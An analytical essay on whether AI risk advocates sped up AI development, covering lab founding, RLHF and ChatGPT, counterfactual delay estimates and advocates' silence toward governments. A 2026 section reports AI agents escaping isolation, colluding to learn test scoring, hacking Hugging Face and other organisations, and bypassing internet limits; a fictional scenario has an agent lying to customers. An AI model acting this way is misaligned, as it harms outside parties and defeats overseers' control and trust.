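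### From £2 million to $725 billion

The critics trace a chain of events from DeepMind's first £2 million in 2010, through its sale to Google and the launch of OpenAI, to ChatGPT. By January 2025 investors valued OpenAI at about $157 billion.

Ngo counts the launch of ChatGPT among the events that have most accelerated AI, because it drew many billions of dollars into the field. He cites an estimate that AI investment made up 39% of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, put the four companies' planned spending on data centres and other capital goods that year at 77% more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025.

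The last of these sums is more than 200,000 times the first, but that ratio is not evidence of cause, because most of the $725 billion depends on chips, research and customers that DeepMind's early investors had nothing to do with. The more relevant question is how much later the spending would have come if one of the earlier events had not happened. Two well-informed people have tried to estimate this for ChatGPT.

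In early 2023, Paul Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defending his decision to work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique behind ChatGPT that he had helped to develop. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected in a comment below the post that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, mainly by setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft, and that RLHF deserved much of the credit.

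Christiano thought this far too high. He said the public had badly underestimated language models and somebody was going to correct the mistake soon, probably when GPT-4 came out. He also objected to how credit was being assigned. OpenAI's existence, Google's early decision not to build very large language models, Microsoft's willingness to invest and a dozen other things all affected how much money went into AI. If each gets full credit for everything that followed, the credits add up to many times the actual investment.

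Habryka and Christiano disagreed less once they compared numbers. Habryka was counting all spending on AI, which he guessed was $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano readily accepted this. He estimated that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought this money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending, and because there was a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race.

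Both men made their guesses within months of the event, and each had a side to defend. Another participant thought Habryka's investment totals looked inflated, though spending in 2025 and 2026 has since made them look less strange. The two estimates also concern only the release of one product. Christiano says GPT-4 would have caught the public's attention anyway, but GPT-4 was also an OpenAI model and would not have existed without the company.

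The same problem affects most of the obvious substitutes. Anthropic had a chatbot, Claude, and chose not to release it before ChatGPT. DeepMind had one called Sparrow, built under Irving, who had come from OpenAI. Either might have taken ChatGPT's place within a year, but former OpenAI staff had founded Anthropic, and the advocates had helped DeepMind find its first investor. Each laboratory looks easy to replace if we assume the others would still have existed. To find out what the advocates changed, we have to ask what Google, Microsoft, Meta and Baidu would have done without OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, or at least with all three founded later and by other people.

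### How much time?

One LessWrong commenter thinks that without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or anyone to fill their place, other people and companies would lead the field, and progress by 2025 would be perhaps six months to a year behind where it actually was. On this view, Yudkowsky's introductions slightly sped up something that was going to happen anyway. The commenter presents the figure as a guess and offers no calculation for it. It may well be right, but it could also be several times too high or too low.

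A made-up calculation shows why. Take three events: the founding of DeepMind, the founding of OpenAI and the release of ChatGPT. For each, suppose there is some chance that a replacement would have come along, and that the delay is short if it did and long if it didn't. "Delay" here means how far the whole field would have fallen behind, which can be much less than the time taken to start the substitute company. The expected delay is then

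(chance of a replacement × short delay) + (chance of none × long delay).

| Event removed | Chance of a replacement | Delay with one | Delay without one | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **If replacement is easy** | | | | |
| DeepMind | 90% | 1 month | 12 months | 2.1 months |
| OpenAI | 90% | 2 months | 12 months | 3.0 months |
| ChatGPT | 90% | 1 month | 6 months | 1.5 months |
| *Total* | | | | *6.6 months* |
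| **If replacement is hard** | | | | |
| DeepMind | 50% | 6 months | 24 months | 15.0 months |
| OpenAI | 40% | 12 months | 36 months | 26.4 months |
| ChatGPT | 60% | 3 months | 12 months | 6.6 months |
| *Total* | | | | *48.0 months* |

The total speed-up is about half a year if replacement is easy and four years if it is hard, and either set of assumptions is reasonable. But both totals assume that none of these events would have happened without the advocates, which is too strong. If DeepMind instead had a 30% chance of not appearing without them, and OpenAI and ChatGPT had a 50% chance of both not appearing, the expected speed-up falls to about three months with easy replacement and 21 months with hard replacement.

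Nearly half of the four-year total comes from the possibility that nobody would have taken OpenAI's place. People argue a lot about DeepMind's first investors, but the calculation depends much more on whether someone outside the advocates' circle would have spent large sums on language models around 2020 without OpenAI to copy.

Adding the delays together probably overstates the total, because they could overlap. A field that starts late may also catch up. Chips would have kept improving in the meantime, so the first company to try a large language model in, say, 2024 could have started with a much bigger one. Christiano has used this sort of argument to defend work that speeds up AI, claiming that progress now leaves less room for a sudden jump later.

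Ngo distrusts this argument. Research takes time and later work builds on earlier work, so in the simplest model an early start brings everything forward. He says the people who made such arguments always seemed to assume that the bottleneck was something they weren't speeding up. Hardware was the most plausible candidate, but the AI boom is now paying for a vast expansion of hardware too. If the boom had started later, some of those chips would not already have been built when it began.

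More evidence could reduce some of the uncertainty. Founders Fund and other investors must have records of the AGI companies that approached them between 2010 and 2015, and it would help to know how many there were and what became of the founders they turned away. Google's internal papers might show when it planned to release a chatbot before ChatGPT pushed it to move sooner. It would be even more useful to find a team at Baidu, Microsoft or Facebook that was planning very large language models before GPT-3, with no money or staff from the laboratories discussed here. One good example would make the easy assumptions much more believable. If a careful search found none, the speed-up was probably more than a few months.

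### Replaceable and still responsible

Ngo thinks that many of his colleagues have used replaceability as an excuse. He argues that if two groups are each trying to do something bad, both are responsible for taking part, even if it would still have happened with only one of them. Suppose two men push a parked car off a cliff, and either could have done it alone. Each can truthfully say that the car would have gone over without him, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody is to blame.

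This argument is convincing about blame if what the groups did was bad, but Ngo leaves open whether speeding up AI was bad. It does not settle how much difference the advocates made. Someone deciding whether to warn a billionaire about AI, or to introduce him to a founder, still needs to know what is likely to happen if she doesn't.

But Ngo also points out that researchers who worried about AGI were working at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. He expects that those who launched ChatGPT told themselves that someone else would do it if they did not. That someone was most likely a researcher at one of the other two companies who was reasoning the same way. The researchers were replaceable partly because they had not agreed to hold back.

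## The case that safety-minded laboratories were better than the alternative

If somebody was going to build AGI anyway, the advocates' main effect may have been on who built it. One LessWrong commenter recalled expecting, ten years earlier, that AGI would come out of finance, or from a company such as Google, Microsoft or Facebook that gave little thought to the danger. The commenter was pleased to see DeepMind and OpenAI leading the field instead, and credited Yudkowsky with the change. On this view, the warnings may have brought AGI closer, but they also meant that people who took the danger seriously would be the ones building it.

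The contrast between the laboratories and the big companies is not clear-cut, because Google has owned DeepMind since 2014 and Microsoft has paid for much of OpenAI's work since 2019. In his exchange with Christiano below *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka called Google and Microsoft much less careful than the laboratories, which had until then kept a good deal of independence. The safety-minded founders did not replace the big companies, so the case for them has to be that their presence has made the whole field more careful than it would otherwise have been.

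### A world in which nobody worried

An essay posted on LessWrong describes an alternative history in which Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, nobody founds DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, and AGI remains a subject for science fiction. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese laboratories develop neural networks for jobs like translation. In 2021 cloud companies quietly begin renting out large language models, which everyone regards as clever parrots. Hardly anyone trains them on human preferences, because that is expensive and customers can deal with bad behaviour themselves.

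The problems are small at first. A telecoms company rewards its automated agent for closing complaints quickly, and the agent learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited. A hospital's agent, trying to reduce questions from nurses, writes discharge plans in jargon that the nurses copy without fully understanding. Each organization fixes its own fault and carries on. Computing keeps getting cheaper, so the big companies can move fast when they discover how much better larger models work. In 2026 a model the size of GPT-4 costs them a few million dollars instead of a hundred million or more. By 2028 they have roughly caught up with a well-known forecast for our own world, and people are only starting to treat safety as urgent.

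The author acknowledges that this is a story, not evidence. It is meant to challenge what the author considers an equally fictitious story, that a world without the advocates would have had more time to make AI safe. It does that well, since extra years do little for safety if nobody uses them to work on it. But the ending depends on convenient assumptions. ASML, the Dutch company with a monopoly on the machines that make the most advanced chips, licenses its technology to other firms during the pandemic, which removes a bottleneck that would have slowed the late rush. The author also assumes that Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two eminent computer scientists who have warned about AI in our world, never worry about it, though they might well have started without any help from a blog. With an ordinary supply of chips and a few eminent scientists worried about AI, the world without the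 advocates would develop AI more slowly and be more aware of the risks.

### What became of the promises

DeepMind's founders were the first to try to bind a rich company to rules about AGI. But four months after their Ethics Board first met at SpaceX, Musk helped launch a competitor. The founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group. In 2025 Google dropped a public pledge not to use AI in weapons, although the founders had made a ban on military use a condition of the sale. Hassabis co-wrote the blog post that announced the change.

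Concern about AGI was also weaker inside DeepMind than its founders' views would suggest. Ngo recalls that by 2018 Hassabis had almost all the executive power, while Legg seemed somewhat sidelined. Legg's safety team had trouble recruiting and mostly hired people without a conventional background in machine learning. In a comment on *What just happened?*, a former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff says the company told researchers who were asked about human extinction to call such talk science-fiction alarmism, then steer the conversation towards health or the climate. Relaxing this rule took months of internal lobbying. The resistance came from middle managers who did not understand that AGI might be near, not from the top, which suggests that founders can hold strong views without passing them on to their organisation.

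In its public *Charter* (2018), OpenAI promised that if a careful project with good values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help that project. The promise is unusual for a company, and it addresses the worry that each new laboratory adds to the race. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough, and it has gone on competing.

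OpenAI's structure changed as its need for money grew. In 2019 the non-profit created a company whose first investors could earn up to a hundred times what they put in. In 2025 that company became a public benefit corporation without that cap. The non-profit kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the board. The non-profit's directors had already used their power in November 2023, when they dismissed Altman. He returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

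OpenAI's safety teams fared little better. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a group under Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how to control superintelligence, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Less than a year later both leaders left and OpenAI disbanded the group. People familiar with the matter told Fortune that the group had never received the promised share. Leike said as he left that safety had taken a back seat to products, and he soon joined Anthropic. Ngo says he left after OpenAI closed another team, led by Miles Brundage, that studied policy.

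Ngo also came to doubt Altman's sincerity. In 2022 or 2023 he heard Altman argue that faster progress towards AGI would be safer, because it would leave less unused computing power for a sudden leap later. Ngo then learned that Altman was planning to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would produce the surplus Altman had said he feared. Ngo concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives, though Altman could have changed his mind.

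Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, intending to build powerful models and study how to make them safe. A defender of OpenAI's original founders can argue that only a laboratory full of people worried about AGI would have lost so many of them over how to build it. But their departure also created a third serious competitor, based on the same reasoning that had led to OpenAI. Ngo thinks Anthropic overlooks how Dario Amodei's push for larger models at OpenAI helped create the race that Anthropic now says it must win. He adds that Amodei never said publicly that Anthropic meant to avoid advancing the frontier, which made it hard for anyone to object when it did.

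Anthropic did make one promise that would have required a large sacrifice, which was to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company withdrew the pledge in February 2026 and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Altman had made much the same argument to Musk in 2015.

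All three companies started with unusual rules that companies with ordinary founders would probably never have written. But the rules that got in the way of money or competition mostly did not last, and a promise that lapses under that pressure doesn't protect anyone when it is needed.

### Safety researchers and ChatGPT

A more serious objection is Ngo's argument that, at all three companies, people who had joined to make AI safer did much of the work that made it powerful and easy to sell. His main example is RLHF, in which a model learns from people's judgements of its answers.

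The researchers' larger aim was to find out how people could supervise an AI whose work was too difficult for them to check. Paul Christiano proposed splitting hard tasks into parts that copies of a model could handle, Geoffrey Irving proposed having two AIs argue in front of a human judge, and Leike wanted AI assistants to help people evaluate other AIs. All three approaches would require a model to learn from expensive human judgements. As Christiano explains in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, most researchers he talked to before 2017 thought even the simplest version of this was impractical, so he set out to show that it worked.

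Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) worked sooner than the rest of the plan. Christiano's first project, in 2017, succeeded, and in 2019 a team under Irving finished applying the method to language models. A follow-up by Christiano's team looked ready for use in products. The more ambitious forms of supervision took longer, and Christiano admits he expected them to start working with models about a hundred times smaller than those they turned out to need. Ngo says that the next step essentially never came, and that the RLHF papers differ very little from what a far-sighted person trying to make AI more powerful would have written.

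Ngo also traces ChatGPT directly to WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, was building WebGPT in 2021. He argued that the model would be more honest if it could look things up, and several researchers worried about AGI joined him. According to Ngo, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and someone on the team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web".

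### The InstructGPT comparison

The best measurements of what this kind of training added come from InstructGPT, which OpenAI's alignment team built from GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the three stages. First, about forty contractors wrote good answers to some of about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate the answers in that collection. This is supervised training. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a second model, the reward model, learned to score answers as the contractors would. For two answers A and B with scores r(A) and r(B), it estimates

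chance that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The chance is 50% if the scores are equal and about 73% if A scores one point higher. The last stage, which is the reinforcement learning in RLHF, trained the language model on about 31,000 more prompts to get higher scores, with a penalty for straying too far from the supervised version.

The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of the sort of answer wanted. On tasks where the answer should have contained only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. So the training made the model both more truthful and much more useful, and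 nobody could have sold one improvement without the other. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a short web notice by an outside researcher soon after publication, points out that the result should interest even people who care only about what AI can do.

Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. Ngo cites the comparison between the small model and the large one against this view, but he appears to have made a mistake. He inserts a note into his quotation saying that the large GPT-3 had received supervised training. But Ouyang and colleagues list the supervised model separately, and the sentence he quotes refers to GPT-3 without that training. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of all three training stages together. Christiano, one of the paper's co-authors, can accept the result and still believe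 that imitation produced most of the gain.

The same experiments do support a weaker form of Ngo's claim. Ordinary GPT-3 did worst. Showing it examples helped, supervised training helped more, and reinforcement learning helped again. Beth Barnes, another safety researcher, suggested to Ngo that the small model's success was probably exaggerated because it had learned to please the people judging it. That may be partly right, but Ouyang and colleagues also recruited judges who had produced none of the training data, and in a preliminary test they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

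### How much did it matter to ChatGPT?

Christiano bases his own case on two later OpenAI models. The first, text-davinci-002, was trained to imitate outputs that people had rated highly. Its successor, text-davinci-003, was also trained with reinforcement learning, and he thought it only a modest improvement. He thinks ChatGPT became popular because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, at a time when the public underestimated language models. One reader had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002 and found it unimpressive, but thought ChatGPT was clearly better at dialogue on the day it came out. Another thought ChatGPT was about as good as text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had released only days earlier. The two text-davinci models may also have differed in other ways, such as the text they were first trained on.

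In February 2023, Microsoft launched a chatbot for its Bing search engine, known as Sydney, which insulted and threatened some users. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without reinforcement learning, and Habryka took this as a sign that RLHF could determine whether a company can sell a product. Another participant replied that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in a way that earlier models without reinforcement learning did not. Nobody in the exchange had inside knowledge of how Microsoft trained it.

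A third suggestion in that discussion fits most of these observations. Reinforcement learning may do little to improve a model's good answers but a lot to prevent its worst ones. A user comparing two good answers would barely notice the effect, but a company deciding whether to release its model to millions of strangers would care about it very much. If so, Christiano could be right about the quality of the answers, and RLHF could still have made ChatGPT easier to launch.

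The dispute over reinforcement learning also matters less to the founders' record than the amount of argument about it suggests. Even the simpler training that Christiano considers good enough used human demonstrations and ratings, an approach OpenAI's alignment team had done much to develop. Christiano thinks the stronger argument against the safety researchers is that they helped to train large language models at all, and his critics largely agree. He defends the work on RLHF by arguing that other people would have done it once it mattered commercially, and that doing it early let researchers move on to harder problems. But his example of somebody who would have done it anyway is Schulman, who, as Habryka pointed out, was also partly motivated by safety. A team with no ties to these people would be a better example.

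### The laboratories in 2026

For years nobody knew how these companies would respond when their own systems did something alarming. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored.

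OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run, as it described in *Path to Astra* (2026). In September another agent got around the limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI then paused other training of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved a model it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

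In July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

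Both companies gave something up by pausing, and both told the public a good deal about what had gone wrong. OpenAI also let outsiders examine its agents' behaviour. This is some of the best evidence that the founders' concern outlasted their formal promises. But a company that pauses after its agents have attacked someone is not being especially cautious. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet. Some caution also comes from lawyers and frightened customers, regardless of who founded the company. Meta, whose chief scientist for many years dismissed the advocates' arguments, delayed a model that year over safety and security, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

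### What other founders would have left undone

Different founders would probably still have trained their models to do as they were told, because a model that insults customers or ignores instructions is hard to sell. One of Ngo's readers went further and argued that making the current model behave is always one of the main obstacles to releasing it and paying for the next. If so, RLHF or something nearly as effective would have arrived once language models became a business, along with filters, monitoring and some testing before release. The quiet history gives a less hopeful account, in which companies sell unruly models and leave customers to cope. Sydney suggests that an ordinary company might do that for a while, though Microsoft limited the length of its conversations within days of the complaints.

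Companies have much less reason to study failures that customers cannot see, such as a model that behaves well because it has noticed it is being watched, so more of this research would have been lost without safety-minded laboratories. Ngo is harshly critical of most of what Anthropic published as safety research, but praises the work Chris Olah led there on how neural networks compute their answers and calls another Anthropic paper, on whether models know what they know, an interesting finding. Olah had started this kind of work at Google, so some of it might have survived without any of the three laboratories, but with fewer people and less access to the most advanced models.

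Founders also influence how engineers interpret what they see. A reader objected that the quiet world's engineers would discover the same techniques. The essay's author agreed that they would have found ways to make a model reason step by step, but said they would have treated its misbehaviour as an error rate to reduce, rather than a sign that a more capable system might pursue the wrong goal. This seems the most plausible part of the essay, since many engineers in our world take that attitude even after years of hearing the arguments.

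Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team working on how to supervise AI, argues in a reply to Ngo that safety research has made the present situation better than it might have been. Today's models could do a great deal of damage, he says, but mostly don't, and they write out much of their reasoning in language people can read. Marks partly credits the decision to build AI from language models. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected but attributes most of this to luck. That is plausible for the choice of language models, since researchers scaled them up for several reasons and some of the safety arguments may have been excuses. Luck is a less plausible explanation for the models' mostly harmless behavior, because people at these companies deliberately trained them to behave that way.

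Another benefit of safety-minded laboratories is that they hired people who were willing to speak against them. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and warned the public about it, and people listened partly because he had worked there. A company with no interest in AGI's dangers would have hired few people like him. On the other hand, Ngo thinks most of his fellow safety researchers at OpenAI became worse at dealing with powerful people while they were there, and he says he joined partly for the prestige.

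The gains have to be weighed against any time lost because the advocates made AGI arrive sooner. In the discussion below *What just happened?*, a commenter points out that solving visible problems sooner gains very little, because companies will fix them whenever they appear and will have about as long to do it. An earlier AGI leaves fewer years for the problems that are hard to notice and don't affect sales, which are also the problems that safety-minded laboratories brought more people to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 people work on these problems for ten years if the advocates speak up, and 50 people work on them for twelve years if they stay quiet. The first case provides more than eight times as much work, and would be much better if the work can be divided among many people. If progress depends on a few ideas that take a long time to mature, or if most of the 500 end up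 improving products, the two extra years could be worth more.

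## Why many AI risk advocates kept quiet towards governments before 2023

When considering what to tell governments, some advocates already feared that a government that understood AGI might start building it, leaving fewer years before AGI arrived. This fear is older than OpenAI, and most of the people who wrote about it at the time gave reasons other than the example of DeepMind and OpenAI.

### Before OpenAI

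David Chalmers, who spoke at the 2009 Singularity Summit, discussed superhuman AI with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy. They considered whether the government might try to prevent it because of the risks. The consensus was that it would not, because holding back would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. Chalmers described the conversation in a footnote to a 2010 paper and added that an arms race might begin once people understood what such machines could do. Altman used similar reasoning in his 2015 email to Musk, though the rival he had in mind was Google, not China.

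Not everyone at the Singularity Institute thought the subject too dangerous to write about. Shulman (2011), who worked there, argued on a public blog that rival powers might adopt even obviously risky systems to gain an advantage, and that those most cavalier about risk were more likely to take the lead. He also asked whether international agreements could restrain such a race.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* makes the case for caution more fully. Brian Tomasik, a writer on reducing suffering, first wrote the essay in December 2013. He thought there was a decent chance that governments would build AGI first, because he did not expect the armed forces of powerful countries to leave the work in private hands indefinitely. He therefore wanted to know how countries could avoid a race. A friend he mentioned this to warned him that if the idea became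 too widely known, governments might start racing earlier, leaving less time for safety research. Tomasik took the warning seriously and quoted Chalmers's footnote alongside it.

Tomasik also posted the essay on LessWrong, where a reader asked whether he had really just published an idea while leaving open whether anyone should discuss it in public. He replied in the thread, *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, that he had first had two private conversations about whether to post it, and the general view was that sharing it on LessWrong would do more good than harm. He was more hesitant about telling governments. He thought doing so might even help, by curbing a free-for-all among private developers, but he wanted "careful consensus" before anyone tried it.

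Another reader wrote, "One can't warn of the dangers of AI, without bragging of their power." Someone else suggested that governments might not notice AGI until it was too late, and that if this seemed to be happening, "we should probably encourage it". The economist James Miller shared scenes from his book *Singularity Rising*, including one in which an American president orders his generals to proceed quickly because the Chinese programme consists of only twenty software engineers and neither country can check what the other is doing. When a sceptic pointed out that governments had trouble building ordinary websites, someone replied that a government agency had invented the internet.

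Tomasik himself leaned towards talking. In the February 2016 version of his essay, he wrote that his gut feeling was that publicity was "not too risky". He argued that popular films had already made superhuman AI familiar. He also argued that governments could not work out how to verify an agreement without knowing what technology it covered, and that if they started thinking about the problem decades early, they would see they had time to negotiate. He thought a race between governments might be easier to manage than one among a dozen private developers. The essay also quotes Altman's 2015 remark that governments would probably outspend any company once they took the subject seriously. OpenAI was two months old by then, but Tomasik did not use it as an example of a warning that had backfired.

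The essay also cited *Racing to the precipice*, an Oxford report with a simple mathematical model of an AI race. Each team in the model has a reason to skimp on safety to finish first, and more teams or more hostility between them can make a disaster more likely. Surprisingly, having information about one another can also raise the risk. This may be a reason to keep rivals from knowing how far ahead or behind they are, but it is not a reason to hide the danger from them.

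### *Doctor Who* and the public

The LessWrong thread *AGI and mainstream culture* seems to date from May 2017, because its opening post mentions that month's *Doctor Who* episode "Extremis" as the latest. An earlier episode featured an AI that tried, disastrously, to maximise smiles. The author wondered whether advocates should want such ideas to become popular. As long as people associated AGI with the *Terminator* films, it seemed "laughable, nerdy, and unrealistic". If they came to think that whoever built it first could take over the world, an arms race would begin sooner and safety research would have less time to catch up.

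The author wasn't sure whether to believe this, since wider interest might also bring talent and public money to safety research. One reader called it "an incredibly weak argument". This reader expected publicity to help research more directly than it encouraged a race, and asked how anyone knew that top politicians would race rather than cooperate once they were aware of AI. Someone else replied that atomic scientists had failed to prevent the nuclear arms race, which drew the objection that this was only one example. Another concern was that governments might use public fear of AI as an excuse to restrict people's freedom, as they had with terrorism and drugs.

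By then OpenAI had existed for well over a year, and DeepMind was famous for beating the world's best Go players. Nobody in the thread mentioned either company, though either could have been cited as a second case where warnings had encouraged people to build something dangerous.

### The 60% that was not a poll

The most explicit advice to keep quiet appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum on 19 December 2022, less than three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *AGI Timelines in Governance*, Siméon Campos, writing as simeon_c (2022), compared what advocates should do if AGI arrived before 2030 with what they should do if it arrived later. For the earlier case, he recommended that they avoid publicising the risk among the general public, and he wrote "60%" beside the recommendation.

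The percentages are Campos's own estimates, not survey results. A note to his table explains that the figure beside each strategy is his probability that it is more promising under one set of timelines than under the other. By giving 60% to avoiding publicity, he meant that it probably made more sense if AGI came before 2030 than if it came afterwards. The figure is not the share of advocates who opposed publicity, or the chance that publicity would do harm. It was also the lowest he gave to any of his eight recommendations. Misha Yagudin, a reader, complained that he struggled to interpret such numbers because a recommendation can't be true or false. He thought it would be more useful to know how much better one strategy was than another.

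According to *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, the think tank Rethink Priorities contacted 229 people in October and November 2022 whom it had reason to believe knew about the subject, and 107 replied. It asked them, among other things, how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals. Rethink Priorities offered a summary of the results only to people who requested access, so the public announcement doesn't show how many of the 107 wanted to keep AGI away from governments.

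Campos argued that explaining why AI is dangerous is difficult without also explaining why it is powerful, so a warning might persuade governments to join the race sooner. He wrote that defence establishments had a worrying record of not caring whether a powerful technology was dangerous. If AGI was further away, he argued, governments would probably learn about its power anyway, so advocates would lose less by talking about the risk. He said his advice applied only while governments knew little about AGI. Once they were discussing it, he thought telling them about accidents was likely to be a good strategy.

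In the discussion below the post, Campos explained that he was worried about states paying existing laboratories to go faster. He guessed that the most expensive training runs then cost no more than $200 million, whereas a country like France could put $50 billion into AGI by itself. A government starting from nothing hardly seems a threat on his view, since he gave an 85% chance that, if AGI came before 2030, an organisation already trying to build it would succeed first, because newcomers could not gain the expertise in time.

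Campos also thought that a country might believe the warning and race to build AGI because of it, reasoning that its own AGI would be safer than China's. OpenAI's founders had reasoned similarly about Google, but Campos did not mention them. When he wrote about DeepMind and OpenAI, he recommended them as more concerned about safety than companies like Meta. He wanted advocates to spend their time persuading researchers at the leading laboratories, since he doubted that national policy could do much good by 2030. He thought American politicians would act strongly only if public opinion shifted a lot, which would probably take more than seven years.

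Haydn Belfield disagreed with Campos. He expected governments to shape advanced AI whatever the advocates did, as they had come to direct cyber weapons, which private companies often develop. He pointed out that the European Union's draft AI Act already proposed risk management and human oversight for general-purpose systems. Campos doubted that such rules would reduce the worst risks. But he said he would change his mind about national policy if he thought a government was more likely than not to spend over $1 billion in one year working with a laboratory to speed up AGI. Advocates would then, in his view, need to work with governments to prevent really bad decisions. His case for keeping quiet thus depended on his prediction that governments would stay out if nobody drew their attention to AGI.

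Another critic, the science fiction writer Karl von Wendt, was about to publish a novel about the dangers of AGI. He thought that everyone who could help build AGI was already trying to, and that public understanding was the best chance of slowing them down. Campos strongly advised him not to publish before talking to people in industry and policy, because the book might make a catastrophe substantially more likely. Von Wendt said he would publish it anyway.

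### Katja Grace's collection of reasons

Three days after Campos's post, Katja Grace, the lead researcher of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, published *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). She argued that people who feared extinction from AI had mostly dismissed the obvious idea of trying to slow it down, including through regulation. She had discussed this with people for months and collected the reasons they gave. She warned that she was describing her own part of a large community and that people in Washington might talk differently.

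Grace took some of the reasons from an essay by Scott Alexander. In August 2022, he asked readers to imagine oil companies and environmental activists as one "fossil fuel community" who went to the same parties (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022). He thought AI was like this, since two of the biggest safety teams worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. Advocates could instead push for regulation, and even burdensome rules might help by hampering the industry. But Alexander also saw reasons against this, which Grace summarised. Slowing American companies might let less careful people elsewhere win, and coordinating the whole world would be very hard. Advocates would also be turning on friends in the laboratories whose goodwill helped keep safety on the agenda.

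Others had told Grace that regulators did not understand advanced AI and would regulate it badly, or that slowing it down would only postpone everyone's death by a few years. Many thought they had no hope of convincing enough people of the danger. She quoted Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, who predicted that regulation would fail because voters and politicians like new technology, and that AI researchers would come to see the safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Some people had more personal motives, such as hoping to live long enough to enjoy what AGI might bring or not wanting to get in the way of somebody else's project.

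Grace listed more than fifteen reasons and motives, and the founding of DeepMind or OpenAI was not among them. Her list covers slowing AI by any means, so someone who specifically feared government investment might not have thought to mention that fear to her. But she discusses arms races repeatedly in the essay, and could easily have used OpenAI's history to illustrate how a warning can start an arms race.

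She rejected most of the objections. Ignorant regulators did not worry her much, because obstructing an industry takes far less understanding than running it well. For example, the American drug regulator banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though the disease killed 500,000 people a year. She also thought the public could probably be persuaded. A make-up artist had once ranted to her at length about the dangers of AI, and she could not remember having trouble discussing the subject with strangers.

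Grace answered the fear of an arms race with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build AI, which costs one unit. A player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a chance *p* that AI destroys everything, and then both players lose ten units. One player's average result, worked out from these rules, is:

| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
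| **Build** | −1 − 10*p* | 9 − 20*p* |
| **Hold back** | −10 | 0 |

Grace used a 50% chance of disaster. A player who builds alone then loses one unit on average, so a player should hold back if the rival does. If the rival builds, the player should build too, and lose six units instead of ten. With the same payoffs, whatever the rival does, building is better if the chance of disaster is below 45% and holding back is better if it is above 90%.

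Governments that believe AI is very dangerous have less reason to race a rival's programme, especially if the rival has heard the same warning. Grace thought that if AI were bad enough for everyone, good information might be almost all that countries needed to avoid it, just as people everywhere manage not to eat sand.

The game also gives a reason for caution, since a government that only partly believed a warning could still have good reason to build. Grace reported that machine-learning researchers typically put the chance of extinction at 5 to 10%, far below the 45% threshold. But the threshold depends on her made-up payoffs. If each player loses 100 units from destruction instead of ten, it falls to about 8%. A government's response would therefore depend on how much it cared about extinction as well as how likely it thought extinction was.

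### Low expectations of governments

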